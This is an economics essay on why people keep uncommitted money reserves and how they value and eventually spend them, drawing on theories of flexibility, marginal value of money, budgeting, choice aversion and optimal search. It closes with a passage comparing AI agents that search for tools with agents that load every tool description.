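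Ludwig von Mises made the same argument about loans in *Human Action* (1949). He had already written in *The Theory of Money and Credit* that people hold enough money to cover their "probable" requirements. John Hicks argued in a 1933 essay that people with perfect foresight would have no reason to hold money. Milton Friedman's *The Optimum Quantity of Money* says that people hold money to separate selling from buying and to be ready for emergencies, and that both reasons depend on uncertainty. If everybody's life repeated itself, people could arrange all their payments once and for all.

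The argument also has to assume that lending costs nothing. At 4 per cent a year, a hundred euros earns about eight cents in a week, so someone who is certain to spend the money next Friday may reasonably leave it in a drawer. In 1935 Hicks listed the cost of moving money in and out of investments among the reasons people hold cash. Some cash holdings therefore have nothing to do with undecided plans.

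Uncertainty about when to buy something is also different from uncertainty about what to buy. A householder with a boiler near the end of its life may set aside the price of a new one without knowing which month she will need it. She has put off the payment but has already decided how to use the money, so it is not a reserve. She would have a reason to leave that decision open only if she were unsure what to buy.

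The economist William Hutt objected to calling unspent money idle. In *The Yield from Money Held* (1956), he argued that money provides a continuous service by being available. He compared it to a fire engine, which is useful even in the station because it is ready to go out. The Mises Institute's description of Hutt's book *The Theory of Idle Resources* presents his view as a reply to John Maynard Keynes, whose plan for economic recovery was to put idle money, capital and labour to work. Hutt thought an owner could have good reasons to hold any of them back.

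Hutt's comparison of money to a fire engine explains how a holder can benefit from money on a day when she buys nothing. It is less helpful on the question of choice, because the fire brigade has already decided to fight fires and is waiting to learn where and when. Someone with uncommitted cash is ready for many different purchases and may have to choose among them when an occasion comes. She can also hold too much cash, even if cash is useful. Rothbard says that people would not keep cash if it did them no good, but they might keep it out of habit or because they haven't got round to doing anything else with it.

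George Shackle's account of money centres on deferral. He thought people value liquidity because it lets them put off choices when they cannot list everything the future may bring. Hayes recalls in *The Liquidity of Money* that Shackle also complained that Keynes never said what liquidity was. Hayes answers that an asset is liquid in Keynes's sense if its value in consumable goods does not depend on people's changing expectations about the distant future, so its owner can reverse the decision to hold it without loss. This differs from being easy to sell. By Hayes's definition, company shares are not very liquid, while farmland in an agricultural economy could be, even though it sold slowly. Both qualities matter to someone putting off a choice. If the traveller kept her forty euros in shares, she could sell them in seconds but might find, on the morning the bus broke down, that they were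 worth only thirty.

Money can make a very large number of advance decisions unnecessary. In the theory where everyone arranges everything at the start, a contract must specify a good, a date and what has happened by then. Suppose there are 1,000 goods and, as in the earlier case, one of two things happens each year for ten years. There are 2,046 possible situations, counting those at the end of every year and not only the last, so people might want 2,046,000 different contracts. Only ten of the situations will occur, and contracts for the other 2,036 will deliver nothing. Ostroy and Starr give this waste as one reason why people mostly buy things when they need them. They also mention a compromise proposed by the economist Kenneth Arrow, a contract that pays a sum of money if a named event occurs. Only 2,046 of these contracts are needed, one for each situation, because none of them has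 to specify what the money will buy.

But people can avoid writing contracts and still do the planning behind them. In the main model of buying over time that Ostroy and Starr describe, households know all future prices and plan their lifetime consumption at the start. Although they have already decided what to buy, they leave purchases until later because trading that way is cheaper. Shackle's idea that people hold money because they have not decided what to buy is closer to ordinary experience, but these models do not include it.

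### From cheaper exchange to cheaper choice

*Money in a Theory of Exchange* (Thornton, 2000) gives a reason to doubt that money makes choosing easier, even if it makes exchange easier. When trading takes less time, people have more time to produce things or rest, and trades that used to be too much trouble become worthwhile. Thornton counts this wider range of possible trades as a pure gain because the people in his model choose the best one without effort.

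The cost of choosing can change that. Suppose barter offers a shopper three options and money offers thirty, with the same values and choosing cost as in the earlier example. If she examines all three under barter, she gets about 0.69 on average. With money, she gets slightly more if she stops after six but far less if she feels she has to examine all thirty, so money leaves her better off only if she can leave most of the options unexamined.

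The usual reply is that she can make her purchases one at a time. Under barter, she can't decide what to get without also deciding what to give and finding someone who will take it. With money and posted prices, she can consider each purchase separately. Suppose she has ten things to buy and twenty versions of each to choose from. There are about ten trillion possible combinations, but if she considers one purchase at a time, she has only 200 items to look at. She can also make the ten decisions on different days.

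This is a very large saving, and a shopper with a list can get much of it without waiting. The saving depends on her having some idea of what her remaining money is worth to her. Otherwise, to decide whether a better coat is worth another thirty euros, she would have to think about everything else the money might buy.

It also works badly for things that people use together. Suppose one printer costs 60 euros and needs 60 euros' worth of ink a year, while another costs 90 and needs 20. A shopper who chooses the printer before thinking about ink will probably buy the cheaper one and spend 120 euros in the first year instead of 110. To avoid the mistake, she has to consider both purchases together. The same difficulty arises with a house, a job and a school for the children, where each choice affects the others.

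Not everything has a posted price. Ostroy and Starr assume that prices are settled before trading begins, and the trading posts in Starr's model announce theirs. Someone buying a house or hiring a builder may have to ask for quotations, compare offers that differ in what they include, and bargain. Money makes it easy to pay the builder, but choosing one is most of the work.

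## How a reserve can be valued without listing its uses

Someone who keeps a reserve, like the traveller with her cash, has to decide how much to keep. A sensible amount depends on what the money is worth to her, which depends on what she might do with it. So it seems that she has to go through the possible uses before she leaves home. In that case, deferring the choice saves no effort, because she has to do the same work to value the reserve.

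### The work that valuing seems to need

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. Suppose someone always finds a set at least as good as any smaller set inside it. Kreps showed that, under some further mild conditions, she chooses as if she were uncertain about her own future tastes. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, writes the value of a set *A* as

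*V*(*A*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × max *u*(*x*, *s*).

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of having taste *s*, *u*(*x*, *s*) is how much she would then like option *x*, and the maximum is over the options in *A*. She finds the value of the best option for each taste and averages these values, weighted by probability.

Suppose the traveller may have an hour to fill at the airport, and twenty euros would buy a meal, a seat in the lounge or a book. The invented figures below show how much she would enjoy each, depending on how she feels.

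| | Hungry (50%) | Tired (30%) | Bored (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Lounge | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Book | 1 | 2 | 8 |

A meal voucher is worth 6.2 to her on average, a lounge pass 5.0 and the book 2.7. Twenty euros in cash will buy whichever she turns out to want most, so it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.3 on average, 50% more than the meal voucher.

She needed nine figures to find this. With twenty possible purchases and ten moods, she would need 200. If she could afford several things at once, she would also have to value combinations, since a meal and a book together may be worth more or less than the two separately. Twenty things make about a million combinations, so ten moods would require more than ten million figures.

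Cleverer methods do not remove the difficulty entirely. In *The complexity of the consumer problem*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021) consider a shopper who wants devices that together can make calls, send email, play music and so on. They show that deciding whether she can afford a suitable combination is NP-complete, like the kidney-exchange problem. They also argue that the difficulty grows with income. A graduate student living on $25,000 a year has little left after rent and food, so she can compare options such as a concert and a pair of jeans. Once she is a professor, she can't imagine everything she could afford. The objection is therefore more serious for a large reserve than for a small one, although kidney exchanges show that people can often solve realistic cases of an NP-complete problem.

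Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, describe an attempt to list the other uses of a small sum of money. One of them had eaten a $3 truffle, and a friend asked whether it was worth the price. He thought of six chocolate bars, a sports magazine, a better glass of wine and a slightly bigger apartment next year. Then he remembered that he paid $49 a month for satellite television he hardly watched, money that would buy plenty of truffles. He gave up and said he didn't know.

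### Questions that need only part of the answer

Many decisions about a reserve do not require knowing its full value. If a meal voucher costs as much as the meal itself, the traveller can prefer to keep the cash without using any of the figures in the table, because she could do anything with the cash that she could do with the voucher. She needs figures only when the voucher is cheaper, to decide whether the discount makes up for the lost choice.

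A single good use can also be enough to justify a reserve. Suppose missing the flight would cost the traveller 300 euros, a taxi costs 40, and the bus breaks down on one trip in 20. Having the taxi money saves her 260 euros on that one trip, or 13 euros a trip on average. If she would rather carry 40 euros than lose 13 euros a trip, she should carry it. Meals, books and umbrellas can only strengthen the case, so she can ignore them. She needs to think of only one use that is valuable and likely enough. This method gives a minimum value for the reserve, but she can't use it to decide whether to take 60 euros instead.

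A holder can also decide whether to keep a reserve by comparing the return she would give up with the effort of planning her spending. *Know thyself... or carry a wallet*, a 2015 post on the blog Moneyness, comes close to arguing that people hold money to save themselves the effort of choosing. It says that people rarely have the time, knowledge or energy to map out their future tastes, so they keep money available and give up the higher return on a less liquid investment. On this view, a holder should think harder about her future wants only while the extra return is worth more to her than the effort. If 1,000 euros would earn 4 per cent in a fixed deposit and 1 per cent in a current account, keeping it available for a year costs thirty euros. A person who would need a whole weekend to plan her year's spending can judge that the planning is not worth thirty euros without putting a value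 on the reserve.

### The value of one more dollar

To decide how much to keep, a holder has to compare a little more money in reserve with a little more spent or invested elsewhere. She needs only the value of a small addition, which economists call the *marginal value of money*. *Tractable Consumer Choice* (Friedman and Sákovics, 2015) proposes using this value as a rule for everyday spending. In the paper's example, John has just remembered his wedding anniversary, and the only liquor store in town has one bottle of champagne, at $100. In the most complete textbook theory, he would have to weigh the purchase against everything else he might buy for the rest of his life. Such a plan would contain about 10^100 quantities by the paper's count, one for each combination of good, date and circumstance.

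John can instead remember one number, λ (lambda), the satisfaction he would get from spending another dollar on something else. If λ is 1, he should buy the $100 bottle of champagne only if it will bring him more than 100 units of satisfaction. This lets him compare the bottle with what money is generally worth to him, without working out which other purchase it would displace.

When he can choose only one of several things, he has to check whether the extra money for a more expensive one brings in more than λ per dollar. Suppose the shop also has a $40 bottle that would bring him 80 units, while the $100 bottle would bring 150. The cheaper bottle gives him 2 units per dollar and the other only 1.5. But the extra $60 buys another 70 units, which is more than the 60 he could get elsewhere, so he should buy the expensive one.

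The rule saves effort because John can use the same λ many times. Friedman and Sákovics take a lifetime income of $1 million and assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money a person has left. Spending $100 on champagne then raises λ by only about 0.01 per cent. A $30,000 car would raise it by about 3 per cent and a $300,000 house by about 43 per cent. John can ignore the change for the champagne and perhaps for the car, but not for the house.

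Many people instead set a fixed budget for each kind of purchase. Friedman and Sákovics argue that this wastes money, because the last dollar will usually do more good in one category than in another. Someone with $10 set aside for caviar will spend it on caviar even if every gram is worth less to her than what its price would buy elsewhere. A fixed budget also makes her slow to take advantage of an unexpectedly low price.

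But John still has to estimate λ, and its true value depends on the whole of the rest of his life. Friedman and Sákovics suggest that he estimate it about once a year, or when he gets major news, thinking about the future only in broad categories, since he cannot foresee the details anyway. He still has to deliberate, but much less often. However, a single mistake now affects many decisions. If his λ is too low, he will spend too freely on everything.

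The rule is less reliable for someone who earns little on savings and pays a lot to borrow, because λ jumps when she runs out of cash. Friedman and Sákovics expect that people who live paycheck to paycheck and follow the rule will set λ too low and run short before the end of the month.

The traveller is in a similar position, because her lifetime income doesn't help her at a bus stop if she can spend only what is in her pocket. Her extra euros also differ greatly in value. The taxi costs forty euros, so thirty-nine won't pay for it, and a forty-first may add almost nothing. A single marginal value works best when the stock of money is large and the purchase is small. It is usually easier to value a small emergency reserve by thinking about the emergency.

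### Dividing money among broad groups

Households often decide first how much to spend on food, clothing and housing, and only later what to buy within each group. The money for food is then partly a reserve, because the household has not assigned it to any particular dish. In *The Empirical Implications of a Utility Tree*, Strotz (1957) worked out when this method, now called two-stage budgeting, could get the most from a household's money. Strotz assumed that a person's satisfaction depends on how well off she is in each group, which in turn depends only on what she buys within that group.

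The second step, spending each group's money without looking at the other groups, works under a condition called *weak separability*. The rate at which she would trade one item in a group for another must not depend on what she has outside the group. For example, how many apples she would give up for a loaf of bread must not depend on how many coats she has. Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975) report in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* that this condition is necessary and sufficient.

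The condition can easily fail for clothing and housing. A person may prefer one thick coat to four shirts if her flat is cold, but prefer the shirts if it is warm, so she can't divide her clothing money well without knowing where she will live. Blackorby and colleagues imagine a person who gets warmth from clothes and partly from shelter. She also values shelter for its own sake, and getting warmth from it does not use it up. They conclude that there is no price of warmth she could use to decide how much to spend on it.

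Interactions within a group do not cause this problem. *The Complexity of Economic Decisions* (Gabaix and Graeber, 2024) describes someone who likes fish with lemon and so has to choose the two together. If both are in the food group, she can still put off that choice until she goes shopping. It therefore helps to group things that people use together.

The first step is harder to justify. A household manager who knows every individual price can always work out the right amount for each group, but this saves her very little work. She would rather use one price for food, another for clothing and so on. In 1959 the economist W. M. Gorman asked when this is possible for someone whose preferences are weakly separable, and found two cases.

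In the simpler case, as long as prices within a group stay the same, she buys its items in the same proportions however much she spends on the group, so twice the money buys twice as much of each item. If *y* is the money for food and Π is the price index for food, *y*/Π measures how well off she is in food, and she needs no other information about food prices to compare food with clothing.

In the other case, her total satisfaction is the sum of amounts from each group. Each amount has the form ψ(*y*/Π) + *A*, where ψ is an increasing function and *A* depends on relative prices within the group but not on *y*. Moving a euro from food to clothing doesn't change either group's *A*, so she can leave *A* out of the decision, and one price index per group is again enough.

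Real spending often fits neither case. Suppose a household buys only rice when its food budget is small and spends everything beyond a certain amount on meat. If meat doubles in price, another euro for food is worth as much as before to a household on the small budget but only half as much to one that already buys meat, so no single price of food is right for both. Even where Gorman's conditions hold, someone has to calculate the amounts. Gorman did not supply a procedure for this, but *Homothetic Separability and Consumer Budgeting* (Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues, 1970) constructs one.

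Two-stage budgeting lets a person put off choosing a dinner, but it works less well for money that might go to any group of goods. To decide how much to leave completely unassigned, she still needs to estimate what an extra euro is worth.

### Borrowed and learned values

Other people's evaluations can provide part of that estimate. An organisation that can rent out processor time at two euros an hour knows that 1,000 hours are worth at least 2,000 euros to it, even if it has not planned any computations. The rental price reflects what many other users expect to do with the time, so the organisation does not need to repeat their evaluations. Two organisations with different aims could agree on the figure. But the figure holds only if each can find customers for that many hours when it wants the money, and a large holder may drive the price down by renting out its hours.

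A market price converts the value of processor time into money but doesn't determine what the money is worth to its owner. Price lists show what a euro will buy, not how much she will want those things. She can get some idea from people in similar circumstances. Gilboa and colleagues point out that it is hard to find the best way to spend an income but easy to check whether someone else's way would be an improvement. In their example, John buys a coffee and a newspaper every morning and thinks he cannot afford $99 a month for a car. His friend Mary tells him that he could if he gave up both, and he buys the car. She told him no new facts, but he hadn't thought of that combination and could recognise at once that it was better.

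Someone could copy the size of a reserve in the same way, for instance by keeping three months' expenses in the bank because her sensible friends do. But she may need years to find out whether that is enough, whereas John soon knows whether he likes driving to work. Her friends may also have safer jobs and so need less.

Experience can supply values too. Chess players learn to count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A player who can exchange a knight for a rook will usually do so without planning how she will use the rook. The values reflect how useful the pieces have been on average over a great many games, so they can be badly wrong in a particular position. A rook is worth nothing to a player who is about to be checkmated, and a pawn one step from becoming a queen is worth far more than 1.

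In *reinforcement learning*, a computer program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. Many such programs learn a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from each situation. Suppose a program estimates a situation's value at 5, then receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a situation whose value it estimates at 6. The first situation now appears to be worth 7. If the program corrects its estimates by a tenth of the error each time, it raises the first value to 5.2. After many corrections, it can act on the stored values without searching through everything that might follow.

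Friedman and Sákovics suggest that shoppers update λ by a similar method. Suppose λ is 1, and something that takes up 10 per cent of a shopper's spending becomes cheaper, so that another euro spent on it would bring 1.5 units at her usual quantity. If she gives this news a weight of 0.8 because the change looks permanent, her new λ is 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 1.5 = 1.04. For a one-day sale she might use a weight of 0.1, which would raise λ only to 1.005. In both cases she slightly raises her estimate of what money is worth after looking at only one price.

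Krishna and Sadowski, in a 2010 working paper, extend Kreps's theory to decisions about saving. In their version, the value of what a person has depends on what she consumes now and on the value of what remains for later. This has the same form as a value function. Their result concerns how a consistent saver would rank her choices, but does not include a way to learn the values.

Learned values make decisions less work because the learner has already done much of that work, sometimes over millions of trials. They are reliable when the future resembles that experience, but least reliable for a resource whose most important use nobody has tried yet. The possibility of new uses is part of the reason for holding a general-purpose resource.

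### Contingencies that nobody can list

Kreps derived the complete list of future tastes in his formula from a person's choices, without assuming that she had written one. Someone who consistently prefers larger sets of options can satisfy the theory's conditions without knowing the formula. In 1992 Kreps reinterpreted the theory as a model of people who know that they cannot foresee everything.

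*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) describes an agent who may know only that "something happens" between choosing a set of options and choosing from it. She cannot list the possible events, but she may care only about how they would change her ranking of the options. The number of possible rankings is limited, however many events could occur. Three options, for example, have only six strict rankings. Similarly, a traveller can allow for the possibility of wanting a taxi without imagining every reason she might want one.

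It may be impossible to tell from a person's choices alone which list of tastes fits. In one example, there are three dishes, and a person always prefers a menu with more of them. Both lists of tastes below produce exactly this preference when she adds up the score of the best dish on the menu for each taste.

| | First set of tastes | Second set of tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Dish 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
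| Dish 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Dish 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

Under the first set, a menu of one dish scores 4, a menu of two scores 5 and the full menu scores 6. Under the second, the scores are 3, 5 and 6. Dekel and colleagues tell such cases apart by adding lotteries to the menus. For example, a menu might offer a choice between dish 1 and a lottery with even odds of dish 2 or 3. Adding a lottery with even odds of dish 1 or 2 leaves the score at 5 under the first set but raises it from 4.5 to 5 under the second. They prove that choices among menus of lotteries essentially determine the list of tastes, as long as the person values each lottery at its average when she finally chooses.

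Probabilities are harder to recover because, as Sadowski notes, observers cannot separate how likely a taste is from how strongly the person would feel. If two tastes are equally likely and each has 10 at stake, the person makes the same choices as if one had a probability of 80 per cent and a stake of 6.25 and the other had a probability of 20 per cent and a stake of 25, because probability times stake is 5 in every case. Sadowski shows that observers can separate probability from strength of feeling if public information arrives before the final choice and changes the person's ranking of menus enough. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that a liking for larger menus is also consistent with extreme pessimism about one's future tastes, with no averaging across them.

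Dekel and colleagues leave open whether their agent foresees her possible tastes or merely acts as if she did. If she foresees them, she may still have a lot of calculating to do. If she doesn't, the theory doesn't explain how she chooses so consistently. Their work answers the claim that a reserve makes sense only for someone who can list future events, but it doesn't provide a method for deciding between forty euros and sixty.

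### How often buyers think of other uses

Frederick and colleagues tested whether people consider other uses for their money when they buy something. The value of the best alternative that a choice rules out is its *opportunity cost*. In their first experiment, 150 students imagined that they could spend $14.99 on a DVD they had wanted for some time. Half of them saw the option to decline worded as "Not buy", and the other half saw it worded as "Keep the $14.99 for other purchases". The second wording reduced the share who would buy from 75 to 55 per cent, though it contained no new information.

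In other experiments, participants chose between a cheaper and a more expensive product, and some were told how much money the cheaper one would leave them. In the telephone experiment, participants instead first listed things they would like to buy for about $20, in what looked like an unrelated study.

| Choice | Participants | Chose the cheaper one without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
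| iPods at $299 and $399 | 196, about half of whom bought neither | 37% | 73% |
| Mugs at $3.99 and $10, with real money | 88 | 40% | 60% |
| Stereos at $700 and $1,000 | 110 | 59% | 82% |
| Telephones $20 apart | 150 | 30% | 47% |

The stereo experiment also included a group who read that they would "spend $300 more" on the better model. That made the price difference just as obvious, but only 51 per cent chose the cheaper stereo. The reminder therefore seems to work by making people think of other things to do with the money.

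Thinking harder did not have the same effect as the reminder. In another stereo experiment, with 235 students, some listed every advantage and disadvantage they could think of before choosing. Among them, the reminder still raised the cheaper stereo's share from 70 to 86 per cent. Only 13 per cent of those without a reminder wrote anything about other purchases, compared with 30 per cent of those who had one.

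Later experiments found smaller effects. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, combined 39 experiments, with 14,005 observations in total. Some of the experiments were about health care, charity or the use of time. On average, a reminder multiplied the odds of choosing the option it favoured by 1.48, or by 1.34 without the original experiments, which were outliers. If 75 per cent of people would buy the DVD without a reminder, the lower figure implies that about 69 per cent would buy it with one, rather than 55. Maguire and colleagues also found signs that some studies with weak or opposite results had gone unpublished, but these signs disappeared when they left out the original experiments.

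The experiments are good evidence that people hold and spend money without reviewing its uses. That alone is not a mistake, because someone who followed Friedman and Sákovics's rule would not think about other purchases either. λ would already stand for them, so a reminder that she will have $300 left should make no difference to her. Because reminders do make a difference, at least some people must be using too low a value for money, or none at all, when nobody prompts them. A reminder may also make some people too careful. Frederick and colleagues acknowledge that buyers rarely regret paying for quality, but add that people may lose track of what else they could have had.

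People also differ in how much a reminder affects them. Among participants who described themselves as free spenders, the reminder raised the cheaper stereo's share from 41 to 87 per cent. Among those who found it painful to spend, the share rose only from 65 to 80 per cent, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Frederick and colleagues suggested that very poor people might also be keenly aware of what else they could buy, but later experiments found that reminders affected people with low incomes too.

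The value people put on leftover money also depends on which use comes to mind. Frederick and colleagues found that mentioning the spare $300 was much less effective when they gave a weekend in Des Moines, Iowa, as an example of how to spend it. In another study, adding a $300 video recorder to the cheaper stereo made it more attractive than leaving the $300 unmentioned, even though buyers could have used the cash to buy the recorder or anything else at that price.

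## Choosing when the time comes to spend

The traveller can carry forty euros for years without deciding what to buy, but to spend them she has to choose something. If choosing then takes as much effort as it would have taken before she left home, waiting has only postponed that effort. Someone who dislikes choosing would still have a reason to keep her reserve small, because a larger one would eventually leave her with more options to choose from.

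### Wanting a shorter list later

In Kreps's theory, nobody minds having more to choose from. *The price of flexibility* (Ortoleva, 2013) studies people who do mind, because choosing from a long list takes effort. A 2008 draft of the paper gives the example of three phone companies that differ only in the plans they sell. Company A has three plans, B has those three and three more, and C has forty, including B's six. A customer may prefer B to A because she is more likely to find a plan that suits her, and B to C because she doesn't want to compare forty plans.

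In Ortoleva's theory, a list is worth the value of its contents minus the effort of thinking about it. Suppose the customer would value the three lists at 6, 8 and 9 if thinking took no effort, and that the effort subtracts 1, 2 and 5. The lists are then worth 5, 6 and 4 to her, so she goes to company B.

Her choice of B over C does not by itself show whether she dislikes C's plans or the effort of comparing them. Ortoleva separates the two with a thought experiment. A coin toss will decide which company supplies her, and she has to pick one plan from each company before the toss. She must think about both lists whatever the odds, so a slight bias in the coin makes no difference to her effort. If she would like the coin to favour C, she must think C has the better plans. If she still chooses B when she has to deal with only one company, the effort of comparing C's plans explains why.

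Ortoleva calls this attitude *thinking aversion*. A thinking-averse person who considers a single option better than the contents of a list will always choose that option over the list, because it requires no thought.

A longer list is not always harder to choose from. Ortoleva points out that adding ten million dollars as an option on a wine list would make the decision easier. An urgent need can also make choosing easier for someone with cash. If she is about to miss a flight, a taxi stands out from everything else she could buy. Ortoleva also distinguishes the effort of working out what you want from the effort of finding the best item once you know. Deferral can greatly reduce the first, because by the time a traveller is stranded at a bus stop, she knows what she wants. But deferral doesn't by itself shorten the list of taxi firms she has to choose from.

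### Putting off an unpleasant choice

Ortoleva's theory has only one date for choosing, so it doesn't cover whether a thinking-averse person would rather choose early or late. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) presents a model that does. An agent picks a menu now and an item from it later. When she picks the item, each one appeals to her more or less than she expected, by a random amount, so a longer menu gives her a better chance of finding something that appeals to her strongly. With *n* equally good items, this is worth log *n* (the natural logarithm) to her on average.

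The model then subtracts κ log *n* for choosing from a menu of *n* items, where κ (kappa) measures how much the agent dislikes choosing. The net effect of having *n* equally good items instead of one is therefore (1 − κ) log *n*.

| Equally good items | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 10 | +2.3 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 100 | +4.6 | 0 | −2.3 |

These amounts are large, because in the model an advantage of 2.3 makes the agent ten times as likely to choose one of two things as the other. An agent with κ = 0 always wants another item on her menu. If κ = 1.5 and she has a single item, she wants a second only if she expects to choose it at least 65 per cent of the time, so she would turn down a second item that was only as good as the first.

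Fudenberg and Strzalecki then suppose that the agent will receive her item on a fixed date and can choose it either well in advance or on the day. They prove that an agent with κ = 0 prefers to choose early, while an agent with κ of 1 or more prefers to choose late. (If κ is exactly 1 and all the items are equally good, she doesn't care.) Both preferences come from impatience. An agent with κ = 0 gains from the act of choosing and wants that gain soon, while an agent with a high κ finds choosing a chore and wants to put it off. She doesn't learn anything by waiting, unlike the firm that waits to see the price of widgets.

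Impatience makes the chore of choosing seem smaller when it is put off, but the agent still has to do it. Suppose she counts anything that happens one period later at 0.9 of its value. With κ = 1.5 and 100 equally good items, the chore counts as 2.3 if she chooses immediately. If she delays for five periods, it counts as 1.4 today, and it falls below 0.1 only if she delays for thirty. A more patient agent, who counts the next period at 0.99 of its value, gains even less, since five periods of delay reduce 2.3 only to 2.2.

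If a smaller reserve would give such an agent only ten equally good options in five periods' time, the chore of choosing would seem like 0.7 today instead of 1.4. She may well prefer the smaller reserve for that reason, unless she can shorten the list when the time comes.

Putting off a decision can also turn one choice into many. Fudenberg and Strzalecki compare subscribing to a magazine with deciding about each issue as it appears. Leaving price aside, a reader who would skip three issues in ten does better to subscribe if her κ is above about 0.5. For anyone who would buy most issues, the threshold is below 1, so every such reader with a κ of 1 or more would rather subscribe, even though she would put off a single choice if she could. Fudenberg and Strzalecki mention the choice between liquid and illiquid assets as a similar case. Someone with cash in a drawer may have to decide each day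 whether to spend it. She can avoid this by adopting a rule, such as touching the money only in an emergency, but then she has already decided part of its use.

The model probably exaggerates the burden of holding money, because it counts every item on the menu, including items the agent would never think of. Forty euros can buy tens of thousands of different things. If they all counted, even a small banknote would be a nuisance to anyone with a κ well above 1.

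*Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2016) instead measures the effort of choosing by how much an agent has to learn, not by how many options she has. Suppose a shopper faces a thousand items but already knows that only three could be the best, each with the same chance. In this model, the options she can dismiss at once add no effort, so finding the best item takes no more effort than it would if the shop sold only those three.

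Delay by itself saves no effort in this theory either, because learning something in several small steps takes as much effort as learning it all at once. The agent does save effort if she learns part of what she needs to know from events, as the traveller does from a breakdown. But Steiner and colleagues find that an agent who expects such information later has less reason to study now, and sometimes studies so much less that she makes the right choice less often. She is still better off overall, because she has put less effort into learning.

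### How a need and a search rule shorten the list

The two kinds of cost lead to similar advice if the holder can shorten a long list with little effort. Often a need shortens it for her, as when the breakdown cuts the traveller's twelve possibilities to three. An agent with κ = 1.5 would lose about 1.2 by facing twelve equally good items but only 0.5 by facing three.

Sometimes a reserve is spent even though no particular need has determined its use. A person who inherits more money than she will ever need may wait years without any event making clear how to use it. If she decides to spend it anyway, she has to narrow down the possible uses herself.

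Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best way to choose among options when looking at each one has a cost. In his model, a searcher faces a row of closed boxes. She knows the chances of finding various prizes in each box, but has to pay to open it. She can stop whenever she likes and keep the best prize she has found. For a shopper, opening a box might mean visiting a shop to find out what it charges.

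Weitzman gives each box a cut-off, which is the size of prize already in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between opening the box and leaving it shut. For example, a red box costs 10 to open and contains either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. If she already has a prize of 80, opening the box gives her an even chance of gaining another 20. That chance is worth 10 on average, exactly what the box costs to open, so the cut-off is 80. The table adds two more boxes.

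| Box | Prize | Cost of opening | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 or nothing, equal chances | 10 | 80 |
| Blue | 60 or nothing, equal chances | 5 | 50 |
| Green | 40 for certain | 1 | 39 |

The searcher should open boxes in order of their cut-offs, highest first, and stop once she has a prize larger than every remaining cut-off. She opens the red box and stops if she finds 100. Otherwise she opens the blue box and stops if she finds 60. If that is empty too, she opens the green box and takes the 40. On average she opens 1.75 boxes and ends up with 62.25 after costs. If she opened all three every time, she would get the same prize but end up with 59 on average, because she would often pay to open boxes she didn't need.

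If she had a thousand more boxes, all with cut-offs below 39, she would never open any of them, because she always has at least 40 by the time she has finished with the green box. She would have far more options but would examine no more of them than before.

She still needs to work out the cut-off for each new box, or at least know that it is below 39. Each cut-off depends only on the box itself, so the work grows in proportion to the number of boxes. Without Weitzman's rule, she would have to plan for every set of boxes that might still be closed, which for twenty boxes means about a million sets instead of twenty cut-offs. She can sometimes dismiss a whole group of boxes at once, because a box's cut-off can't be higher than the best prize it might contain. For example, a shopper can ignore a shop in which nothing would be worth 39 to her, without finding out exactly what it sells.

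Surprisingly, the rule can favour starting with the option that is worth less on its own. In one of Weitzman's examples, a company can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes a year and will save either 100 or 55. Omega costs 20, takes two years and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240; otherwise it saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. But the company should try omega first, because a success would end the search and the company can still develop alpha if omega fails. This order is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

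If the company has time for only one attempt, however, it should choose alpha. Weitzman's rule assumes that the searcher can continue for as long as she finds it worthwhile. A traveller whose check-in is about to close may have time for only one phone call, in which case she should ring the firm that offers the best prospect on its own. She may also lose options as she searches, since a taxi driver will not wait while she asks about trains. Prices are often correlated too. If the first taxi firm has no cars because of a snowstorm, the others probably have none either, and Weitzman warns that the best plan can become very complicated when the searcher learns something about the other boxes by opening one.

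The rule also covers only searches that end with a single prize. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) notes that in many searches the agent cares about everything she finds, not only the best item. Spending a large reserve is usually such a search, because the holder can buy several things and the value of one may depend on the others. The paper describes these problems as a mixture of Weitzman's problem and a harder kind, so the simple cut-offs are a more reliable guide to spending emergency cash than to spending a large reserve.

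### AI agents that look up their tools

Software developers have recently tested something close to this on a large scale. AI agents built on language models act through *tools*, small programs that do jobs such as sending a message or searching a database. Developers have usually given the model a description of every tool before it starts work. Models read text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and long descriptions use many of them.

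In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a feature that lets an agent search for tools when it needs them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, descriptions of 58 tools from five services take up about 55,000 tokens. With a similar set of more than 50 tools, an agent that loaded everything used about 77,000 tokens before it began work. An agent that searched used about 8,700, because it loaded only the three to five tools it needed, while the others remained available.

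Searching also made the agents more accurate. *TRACER* (2026) describes another search method and tests it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a library of 128 tools. The method cut the tokens used at each step by 80 per cent and improved accuracy, though by less than Anthropic had found.

| Test | Accuracy with all tools loaded | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 49% | 74% |
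| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (*TRACER*) | 57.2% | 61.9% |

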